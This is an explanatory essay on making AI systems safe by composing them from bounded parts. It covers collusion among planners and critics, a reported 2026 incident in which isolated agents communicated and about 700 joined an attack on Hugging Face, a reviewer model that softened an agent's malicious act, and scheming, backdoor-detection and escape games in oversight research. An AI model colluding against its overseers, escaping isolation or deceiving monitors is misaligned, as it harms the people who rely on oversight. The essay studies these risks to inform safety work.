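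The worry about a strong service is harder to answer. Drexler replies that Soares mistook the argument, which never assumed that the components must have limited intelligence. A planner could be superintelligent and untrustworthy, and the agency could still be safe if rival planners offered alternatives and equally capable critics exposed its tricks. This answers the charge that the model depends on weak components, but each critic is also a powerful system with its own alignment problem. Drexler therefore needs the critics to do their job even when they could gain by helping the planner, which is why so much of his case depends on preventing collusion.

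Even without collusion, an agent that carries out plans may have enough access to cause harm before any monitor reacts. Small steps and tight limits on each task reduce this risk, but only if the task can be done in small steps.

### The economic pull towards agents

Even if an agency would be safer, its owners may have reasons to simplify it. Ngo gives the example of a chief executive who can no longer improve on the strategy one AI system recommends or the way another carries it out, so the company has little reason to keep the executive. Once such executives are gone, the services begin to merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

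Cost and speed both favor a single agent. A reader who defended the open agency model guessed that cross-checking by many models would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware as a single model. He thought companies would pay for the extra hardware where they were liable for mistakes. Another reader worried that an agency with people in the loop would be too slow to stop a hostile AI. The defender replied that AI systems could do the evaluation, and that in a field such as nanotechnology they would have to, because people can't check terabytes of machine instructions. Using AI evaluators solves the speed problem but gives up some of the human control that made the open agency model attractive.

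Someone or something also has to combine the services. Ngo expects an overseer service to do this, which would need to understand the world broadly and follow complex plans over long periods. If the overseer had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system is already a small overseer, but its job ends with a report, while the job of running a company would have no natural stopping point.

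Drexler's model divides this job too, with people choosing the plan and separate systems monitoring it. Ngo had guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services, and said the real disagreement would then be about how well such an overseer could compete. Neither offers a measurement that would settle that disagreement.

Drexler argues in his 2025 essay that even a method guaranteed to produce a well-behaved superintelligence wouldn't be enough for safety, because someone careless or malicious could build a different one. He doesn't claim that AI agencies will stop people from building dangerous agents, but he proposes using them to prepare defences, partly by having some systems plan attacks in simulation while others work out how to stop them. He concedes that this may require human coordination that is difficult to achieve.

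Ngo would not rely on such coordination. He expects unified agents to overtake collections of services eventually, because their internal structure will be more efficient and they will work harder at improving themselves. Soares expects this to happen much sooner, with unified agents improving so fast that they end the world before people using services can prevent it. The disagreement is partly about timing, since a defence that takes ten years to build is useful only if the dangerous agent arrives after it is built. Ngo grants that a superintelligent collection of services would be significantly less likely than a unified agent to cause an existential catastrophe. He valued CAIS most as a research agenda into how systems made of bounded parts behave.

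### Can collusion be avoided?

Collusion here means that components coordinate against their system's purpose. For example, a planner might hide a flaw, and the critics might see it and keep quiet. Drexler argued in the 2019 report that whether sufficiently intelligent systems will collude depends on the circumstances, whereas many researchers had assumed they would always find a way. The first two columns below give the six circumstances he listed that make collusion easier and the six that make it harder. The third shows what happens if every component is a copy of one model.

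| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | If all the components are copies |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Copies are easy to add, but may behave like one actor |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector ruins it | Depends on whether one critic can stop a plan |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives | Prompts can set opposed tasks, but the training history is the same |
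| Free communication | A few limited channels | Designers can limit messages, but copies may coordinate by reasoning alike |
| Repeated decisions with visible actions | Single decisions with little visibility | Designers can clear each copy's memory between tasks |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | No shared knowledge of key facts | Designers can withhold new facts, but all copies know what training taught them |

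Drexler thinks good engineering tends to produce the conditions in the second column anyway. A developer who wants reliable answers will have several different systems propose answers and others look for faults. To get stable results, the developer will use fixed models that keep no memory between problems. The developer will also give each component only the information its task requires.

Critics deter deception much better when they differ from one another. Suppose ten critics review a deceptive plan, and each independently has a 30% chance of exposing it. The plan goes undetected with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so a planner that maximizes expected value would try it only if the gain from success were more than 34 times the loss from exposure. If the ten critics are instead copies whose decisions always match, the plan goes undetected 70% of the time, and the planner would try it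 even if the gain were only half the loss.

The argument against Drexler is that the critics' decisions won't be independent if all the components are much more intelligent than their designers. If every component would do better by cooperating with the others than by exposing them, each may realize that the others see this too, and cooperate without exchanging messages because it expects them to do the same. People can't join the arrangement because they can't predict the components' reasoning well enough to make a deal.

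Giving systems opposed tasks may not prevent collusion. Two systems can compete over a plan for flour and still both prefer an outcome in which nobody can switch them off. Each might accept a coin toss over who gets control afterwards, since an even chance is better than none. Two systems would have nothing to gain from a deal only if their goals were exact opposites, and developers don't know how to train goals that precisely.

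Drexler replies that this objection treats every component as a mind with its own lasting goals. A model can be extremely good at finding errors in engineering plans without having goals beyond the task. To collude, even a component with hidden goals would have to bet that every critic in a varied group would take the same risk, though it didn't share their training and couldn't see their messages. He also points out that he claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute his claim.

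That logic is fair, but developers need to know whether the systems they build are among those that resist collusion. Copies of one model are the most doubtful case, because a copy has little reason to betray the others if it expects them to make the same decision it does. Drexler suggests counting several copies as a single source of information and using different systems for roles that conflict, such as planner and critic. Where copies are unavoidable, an auditor could restart one from a saved state many times and check whether its behaviour changes with the circumstances. Giving copies separate prompts and information also helps, but they still have the same training. A system like Anthropic's, whose agents come from one family of models, has separate roles but lacks the variety that Drexler asks for.

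### What happened when isolation failed

The best evidence about AI agents acting together comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from each other during a test communicated anyway, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

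The deployment lacked most of Drexler's conditions. The agents were similar: 1,074 of the transcripts in METR's main set came from one internal OpenAI model and the other 122 came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents also had a common objective, so they stood to gain from working together. Drexler's second condition is that a single defector can ruin the plan, which is what makes large numbers of agents useful. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in total, but this gave little protection because the attack didn't need all of them to take part.

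OpenAI did intend to limit communication, which is the more troubling part for Drexler's argument. His 2019 analysis assumes that designers can control what information reaches each system in training and in use. The incident shows that a developer can wrongly believe it has isolated its agents. An agency that depended on isolation would need some way to check that its agents were actually isolated.

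However, the incident doesn't test an open agency, because the agents were taking a benchmark and OpenAI hadn't given them opposed jobs as planners, critics and monitors. So it's unknown whether critics with different training would have exposed the plan, or whether a monitor with authority to stop the agents would have acted in time. METR's investigation also didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it belonged to a broader pattern.

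The investigators ran into a version of the problem with copies. There were too many transcripts for people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. METR saw no specific sign that the model was lying, and a reviewer can miss things without colluding. But the investigators couldn't rule out deliberate deception, and they weren't confident they would have caught it.

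## Do systems built from small steps perform as well as a single model?

Developers are unlikely to choose a system that people can supervise if it performs much worse than one that people can't. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that systems built from small steps usually will perform worse, because people are bad at dividing intellectual work. He wrote this as a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered views were kinder.

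### What happens when people divide the work

Wentworth's evidence comes mostly from ordinary jobs. A business owner knows what a contract has to achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a contract expert would write a much better contract than the two of them together. He saw the same thing at technology companies, where product designers who could code did far better than those who had to explain what they wanted to an engineer. Businesses have had good reasons for centuries to find a way to combine different people's expertise, but he thinks they still have no general solution.

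An engineer who agreed with him gave examples from hardware projects. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, and sometimes a problem with a chip went away once the team realised the customer needed something slightly different. Nobody could have written those subtasks in advance. The engineer's teams of ten managed because people constantly explained things to each other, until each understood much of what the others were doing. He thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed completely.

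Wentworth accepts that production lines divide work well, but he objects that a safety method based on factored cognition has to divide nearly everything, so one part that people can't divide may defeat it. This objection seems too strong for composition in general, since a system can leave a difficult part whole and supervise it in another way, as recursive reward modelling does. It is a serious problem for the more ambitious proposals, in which no one works on anything for more than a few minutes.

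Other researchers replied that AI components differ from employees because copies of one model have no careers to protect, and because developers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy. Wentworth found the argument about copying convincing, though he wanted someone to test it on people first. He was less convinced by the argument about careers, because he had worked at startups of about 20 people who all seemed to want the company to succeed, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

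Ought had already tried something similar in 2018. It asked programmers to solve mathematical problems in relay, with ten minutes each before they passed their notes and code to someone new. Working alone, one of these programmers would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. Some spent their whole turn reading a ten-page document. The longest chain had 41 programmers and failed partly because of a one-line bug that nobody found in ten minutes. One programmer made the most progress when the previous one had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

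These results are discouraging but only weak evidence against factored cognition. The players had little practice, 15 of the 40 problems had five or fewer players, and Ought didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone. Players also worked one after another, whereas factored cognition usually involves a tree of separate questions. In a later experiment, Ought split the checking of short arguments about film reviews into steps and showed each participant only one. This exposed some of the bad arguments, but participants disagreed so often about individual steps that Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps.

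Early results with language models were better. In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic had a model split questions into subquestions, answer each in a separate context and then combine the answers. They compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning in one continuous text. Splitting questions made the reasoning more faithful, meaning that the final answer depended more on the written reasoning, but it kept only part of the accuracy that chain-of-thought gains over answering directly. It therefore improved supervision but reduced performance somewhat, although the experiment used question-answering tests and models that are now long out of date.

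### A million steps without an error

The best result for dividing a task into extremely small steps came in November 2025. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

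A model that gets 99% of moves right should make its first mistake after about 100 moves. MAKER deals with this in three ways:

1. **Minimal subtasks.** Each model call makes one move. It receives the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The next call starts from that position and sees nothing else of what came before.
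2. **Voting.** Several calls attempt the same move independently. The system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other answer.
3. **Discarding suspect outputs.** The system throws away any answer that is too long or in the wrong format and asks again, because a model that rambles or breaks the format has often become confused.

To see how well the voting works, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes go to a single rival answer. This is the worst case, since wrong votes usually split. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The result is an equally long sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so the probability that the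 right answer wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

To get the probability of completing the whole task, raise this to the power of the number of steps. For a million steps:

| Accuracy of each vote | Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 2.0 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 3 | 3.1 | 36% |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 99% |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 98% |

Raising the lead from 3 to 4 takes about a third more calls and makes success nearly certain when failure had been likely. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at 99% accuracy a lead of 5 would be enough for ten million steps.

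The small subtasks are essential to this. If each call made m moves, two calls would agree only if they matched on all m, and Meyerson and colleagues show that the computation needed for voting then grows exponentially with m. With 99% accuracy per move and the same lead, the task would take about 2.7 times as much computation at 100 moves per call, and about 23,000 times as much at 1,000.

For the full run, the researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, and required a lead of three votes. They chose these settings to give a 95% chance of success, which requires fewer than about four errors per 1,000 votes. Every step needed at least three votes, so the run took over 3.1 million model calls. Most steps finished within the first three rounds, and the remaining steps added very little to the cost. The researchers estimated that using the small model saved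 thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. Cognizant (2025), the company whose AI lab led the work, also reported that small models gave the most reliability per dollar.

### What the million steps don't test

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program can solve Towers of Hanoi. They chose the puzzle to test whether a system could carry out a very long plan without error, and they supplied the plan themselves by including a simple rule in every prompt. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place. The experiment therefore didn't address Wentworth's objection, which is about finding the right subtasks.

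In a small second experiment, agents proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and other agents voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. It's encouraging that the system could find its own way to split the problem, but multiplication is one of the easiest tasks to split. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to improve models by spending more computation on each answer, concludes that human-designed splits suit familiar processes but can't adapt to each new problem. Splits that a model makes for itself are more flexible, but the model may leave out a necessary subtask.

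Voting also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same. MAKER required an exact match, which is easy to check for a disk position and much harder for a paragraph about folic acid. A model can judge whether two paragraphs agree, but that judgment is another step that can go wrong.

The formula also assumes that the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If only 40% of votes are right and the rest agree on one mistake, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it less than 2% of the time. More voting makes the result worse in this case, and one such step is enough to ruin a chain of a million steps.

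A mild form of this problem occurred in MAKER, where one step took 18 votes to settle. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in the published wrong answers, the model had read one list backwards and mistaken the largest disk on the peg for the top one. Two wrong answers made the same illegal move and counted as different only because they wrote the resulting position differently. If they had matched, the mistake would have been a stronger rival to the right answer.

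Discarding suspect outputs helped mainly with shared mistakes of this kind. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, against about 0.1% for shorter ones, but long answers were too rare to change the average error rate much. The researchers counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been one or two such steps at most. There were many more when the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and fewer when it discarded both.

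*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple model of shared mistakes, in which an occasional case makes every voter much more likely to be wrong. Suppose there are nine voters, each normally wrong 10% of the time, and that in 1% of cases this rises to 80%. A majority vote is then wrong about 1.1% of the time, and over nine-tenths of those errors come from that 1% of cases. Adding more voters would remove most of the other errors but would barely change these.

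Dividing a task also creates handoffs, where one component passes its work to another. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the information lost in handoffs separately from voting errors. If each handoff lost essential information one time in 100,000, a million-step task would succeed less than once in 20,000 attempts, even with perfect voting. MAKER avoids this problem because the full position of the disks fits in a few lines and contains everything the next call needs. Ought's relay players had to hand over a half-formed understanding of a mathematical problem, and many couldn't write it down well enough for the next person to use.

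### Single agents and teams on other tasks

MAKER compared a system that divided a task into very small steps with a single model that had to write out the whole solution. Most practical systems instead use a few agents that each do a large piece of the work, and their results depend heavily on the task.

Anthropic reported that its multi-agent research system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on an internal research test. But agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from using more tokens, and a single agent allowed to use more might get some of it too. Anthropic thought the approach suited valuable tasks with many separate lines of research,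 and was a poor fit where agents all needed the same context or depended closely on each other, as in most coding.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, controls for some of this by giving single agents and four kinds of team the same tools and token budgets. It tests 180 combinations of model, team and task. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score.

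| Task | Arrangement | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Agents under a coordinator | About 81% better |
| Web browsing | Agents that confer with each other | 9.2% better |
| Web browsing | Agents under a coordinator | 0.2% better |
| Planning where each step depends on the last | Every kind of team | 39% to 70% worse |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because different agents can examine revenue, costs and market conditions at the same time. In step-by-step planning, few steps can be done in parallel, and with a fixed token budget, every message between agents leaves fewer tokens for solving the problem. Teams also tended to help less, or even hurt performance, once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task's problems. If this holds for newer models, it weakens the performance case for composition, because it suggests that teams help less as their members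 improve.

MAKER's success on a strictly sequential task looks inconsistent with these results. The difference is probably that its agents never had to plan or consult each other. They had a rule that determined every move, a complete description of the position, and as many votes as they needed.

Teams can help with harder reasoning too. *L-MAD* (2026) studied groups of agents debating legal questions, and found that when a group corrected a mistake that a single agent always made, the agents had usually divided up the analysis. Disagreement among the agents was also a useful sign that a question was difficult. A supervisor with limited time could use disagreement to decide which answers to check, although it wouldn't reveal mistakes that all the agents shared.

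### Rewarding subtasks without keeping them separate

Developers can also divide tasks into subtasks during training and still end up with a single model. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that work in simulated environments. One model, the proposer, explores an environment, sets itself a task and completes it. Along the way it marks subtasks, and the system saves the state of the environment after each one. A second model, the solver, then attempts the same task from the same starting point. Its reward is 1 if it finishes, and otherwise the share of subtasks it completed.

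Rewarding completed subtasks helps because the training method learns from differences in reward among a group of G attempts at the same task. If every attempt gets the same reward, the solver learns nothing from the group. When the only reward is for finishing, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is about 66% for eight attempts at a task the solver completes 5% of the time. Suppose instead that subtasks are also rewarded, and that failed attempts complete none, one or two of them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Even if all eight attempts fail, they get identical rewards only about 0.4% of the time.

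On AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated phone and computer applications, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 59.67% of tasks. The same kind of model completed 62.65% when trained on human-written tasks, data that AppWorld's creators had spent five months generating. Explorer-Zero also beat the best competing method that used no human-written tasks by 7.74 points. Liu and colleagues found that further training on human-written tasks improved the solver.

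The subtasks make training more efficient, but they add little human supervision. The proposer chooses them, a program compares the saved states, and no person judges whether the subtasks are sensible steps. The solver never sees the list of subtasks and can reach the states in any order and by any route. Unlike MONA, which rewards a step only if an overseer approves of it, Explorer-Zero divides tasks almost entirely to improve performance.

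### How far single models get in 2026

Meyerson and colleagues offered their method as an alternative to building ever more capable models, but those models have since improved quickly. METR measures progress with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon was 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its later Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

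A time horizon and a count of steps measure different things. METR's tasks require a model to work out what to do, whereas each of MAKER's million steps required applying a known rule once. So the METR results are better evidence about the kind of work Wentworth had in mind, and they suggest that developers no longer need to divide a day's work into small pieces to get it done.

But a 50% success rate is far too low for many purposes. A project of ten tasks in a row, each at the limit of a model's horizon, would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Even much higher accuracy can be inadequate when there are many chances for error. If a single model got each of the 400 claims in the flour report right 99% of the time, independently of the others, only about 2% of its reports would be free of errors. Checking each claim several times would catch most random errors, but it wouldn't help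 with a study that nearly every copy of the model misreads in the same way.

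## If every part passes inspection, can the whole be trusted?

Composition lets people judge a large piece of work by judging its parts, but this can fail in three ways. Small errors add up across many parts, several parts may share one error, and parts that are harmless alone can do harm together. A remedy for one problem, such as voting, may not help with the others.

### How errors add up

A report with 100 independent claims, each 99% likely to be right, has only about a 37% chance of being free of errors (0.99¹⁰⁰). An inspector could therefore be justified in passing every claim while still expecting the report to contain at least one error.

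The 37% figure assumes that errors are independent. If a single cause makes all the claims wrong together, the report is flawless 99% of the time and entirely wrong the rest of the time. If instead every report contains exactly one error, equally likely to be in any claim, each claim is still right 99% of the time but no report is flawless. So if we know only that each claim is 99% reliable, the chance of a flawless report could be anywhere from 0 to 99%.

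Copies of one model tend to be wrong together. This can make flawless reports more common, but it also makes the 99% harder to establish. If each pair of verdicts has a correlation of r, then n verdicts give about as much information about the error rate as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, checking 100 claims gives about as much information as nine independent checks, which is too few to establish a 1% error rate.

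### Verdicts that share an assumption

Correlation does more damage when people treat agreement as confirmation. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to show that the next generation of agents is safe. The plan has to produce an estimate of the probability that the new model is scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that this estimate could be catastrophically wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

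In one of their examples, ten papers each provide evidence that the new model isn't scheming. To illustrate the effect of a shared assumption with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance beforehand that the model is scheming, a scheming model has a 20% chance of passing each paper's test, and a safe model always passes. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about one in ten million. But suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of how models behave. If there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong, and a scheming model would then pass every test, the chance of scheming after ten passes is almost 5%. Ten more papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it.

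Each of these papers may be correct up to its stated uncertainty, so checking them one by one wouldn't reveal the problem. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols have no good way to combine such verdicts. Most assume that settling the subclaims settles the conclusion, but a safety estimate has to combine probabilities whose dependence on each other is partly unknown. Comparing the papers in pairs may not be enough either. When two fair coins are tossed, the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent in any pair, but any two of them determine the third. Using only a few key papers makes the combination simpler, but the estimate then depends on the agent that chose them.

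Even the smallest subtasks may need judgement. For instance, someone has to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether a different model is scheming. Experts may disagree, yet most protocols assume that one person can answer each subquestion correctly. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing the task helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question whether this holds for alignment research.

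They also expect errors in AI research to be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training on human approval discourages only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some mistakes will be ones a person wouldn't make, such as naming a file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test to the model taking it.

The paper makes an argument without measuring how often models share errors. Much of the argument's force comes from how hard a mistake could be to correct in this use. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible aether, until experiments and a better theory corrected them. A health ministry could likewise change its rules on flour when new data came in, but people may not be able to correct the mistake of deploying a dangerous AI.

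### Inspectors who believe the model

People who check the parts can also introduce a shared error if they tend to trust what the model tells them. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving participants answers from a model they knew was usually right. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language, so that few participants would already know the answers.

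In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model had got three of the four right when the researchers asked it directly. Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

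In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each got 48 questions and about 20 minutes of online research per question. They saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to research. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, so both groups would have done about as well by accepting every answer. On average, the research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, including in the group that could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%.

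Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model scored higher than either the model alone or people without help. On the exam questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well overall by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy requires no skill at catching the model's mistakes, and it becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

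These experiments used old models and simple protocols, and experts thought only about 40% of the research points were likely to help, so the results don't show that better protocols would fail. But if a person sees the model's verdict before checking each of 400 claims, those checks are probably not independent. A sensible precaution would be to have checkers record their own answers first.

### Harm from combining harmless parts

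Errors can also arise when every component does its job correctly. Suppose the flour system has three filters. One removes studies from before 2000, another removes studies with fewer than 500 people, and the last removes studies without a control group. Each rule is defensible. But if 12 studies found harm, and five were old, four were small and three had no control group, the final report will contain no evidence of harm. An inspector could approve each filter without noticing that together they removed all 12 studies. This can happen by accident, but colluding components could also do it on purpose.

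In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) makes a similar point about neural networks. A single neuron can't be deceptive, because deception lies in how the components interact. He therefore calls it an extremely bad approach to inspect a network neuron by neuron and declare the whole thing safe. Each piece needs to be harmless and also unable to coordinate with the others. To achieve this, he suggests analysing the network in terms of pieces that are both simple and independent.

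He speaks for himself rather than for ARC, and his subject is how to estimate a network's behaviour mathematically from its weights. The requirement would be even harder to meet in a system of AI agents, because they have to exchange information to do their work. Combinations can also be dangerous when only the person using them has bad intentions. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt argued in 2024 that people can misuse combinations of models that each seem safe individually.

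### Following one path through the argument

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is a way to judge a large argument without inspecting all of it. One debater answers a question and supports the answer with several subclaims. An opponent picks the subclaim it believes is wrong, and the first debater must support it with further subclaims. They continue until they disagree about something small enough for a person to judge. If every claim has five subclaims and the argument is four levels deep, there are 625 claims at the bottom, but the person judges only one.

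*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. The opponent says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first debater traces the function, and the opponent disputes a single step, a call to a software library. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version the company runs.

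If the opponent can find any flaw that exists, small errors no longer go unnoticed when there are too many claims to check. One false claim among a hundred is enough for the opponent to win. If the rules allow objections to how the subclaims fit together, the opponent could also point out that three reasonable filters had together removed every study that found harm.

Debate, like recursive reward modelling, could in theory let a simple human check settle much harder questions, but the original result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Often, the debaters also can't write out the whole argument for the judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an argument that is short for an AI may become too long for the AI to produce when put in a form people can judge.

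### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this problem obfuscated arguments, had no solution to it, and thought it might also limit iterated amplification.

For example, suppose someone multiplies two secret primes to get a 600-digit number. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that this is false but doesn't know which range to challenge. The smaller factor could be anywhere up to about 10³⁰⁰, so if the debater splits each challenged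 range into ten, the opponent has to guess correctly about 300 times in a row.

The same thing can happen with an argument of 100 steps that contains one error. If the opponent has to choose a step at random, they miss the error 99% of the time. The judge can't conclude much from the opponent's failure to find an error, because a sound argument would produce the same result. Rejecting every argument of this form would also reject sound ones.

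One earlier fix required debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge. This protects an honest debater but gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that nobody has to write down or read most of the argument.

### Estimating where the error might be

Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, removes the need to find the exact flaw. It works like this:

1. A prover answers the question, and an estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
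2. The prover says whether the latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and supports its view with a few subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it wants to dispute, and the two repeat the process for that subclaim.
5. A person judges the claim at the end of the path.

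The prover gains if it is right about the direction of an error and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. Before the last round, its payoff depends on whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent from one level to the next. In the last round, it depends on how those probabilities compare with the person's judgement.

In the argument with 100 steps, the estimator can report that exactly one step is false and give each step a 99% chance of being true. The prover can't identify the false step either, so it will probably choose a true one, where the estimate is off by only one percentage point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

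The main theorem has two parts. An honest prover can guarantee an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the tree and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. And for any strategy the prover uses, some estimator with a limited amount of extra computing power can keep the prover's average payoff to at most

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small margin that shrinks if the estimator does more computation. A payoff close to 1/ρ^(d+1) therefore indicates that the prover is usually answering correctly.

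The fragility measure ρ is defined so that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of changing from its true answer, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose eight of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. Overturning any two of the eight removes the majority. If the two are chosen at random, each supporting study has a 25% chance of being overturned, but the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. For an argument that needs all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100, because errors can be arranged so that each step has only a 1% chance of failing but one step always fails.

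The protocol takes less work than checking the whole argument only if ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims at each level. So it is better suited to conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence than to long proofs in which every step is essential. If the only available arguments are fragile, the protocol tends to reject them even when they are correct.

The approach also assumes that the honest prover knows the answer to every subclaim in its argument, that the person at the end judges correctly, and that training finds the strategies the theorem describes. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't rule out a wrong answer to one important question. The signal also gets weaker with depth. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, the guaranteed payoff is only 1/256 of a unit. The paper's July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem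 that came from an earlier definition of stability. The result is theoretical, and the paper doesn't test it with trained models.

The protocol partly answers the objection about correlated verdicts. Its estimator gives probabilities for whole combinations of answers, so it can represent that two subclaims are likely to be wrong together. But the computation in the theorem grows with 2³ᵠ for q subclaims at a level. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten, so the protocol couldn't weigh hundreds of related papers at once. It still needs a person who can answer the lowest-level questions correctly, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can do this for alignment research.

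### When the overseer is weaker

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes with the capability gap between two models. In four games, 14 language models played as overseers and as opponents, with a few exclusions. The researchers measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. A 400-point lead on this kind of scale corresponds to odds of ten to one in a direct comparison. They fitted lines to show how skill at each game rose with general capability, then used those lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap.

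| Game | The overseer's job | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden opponent | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct answer | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor detects a hidden backdoor in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
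| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseers improve, opponents stay about the same | 9.4% |

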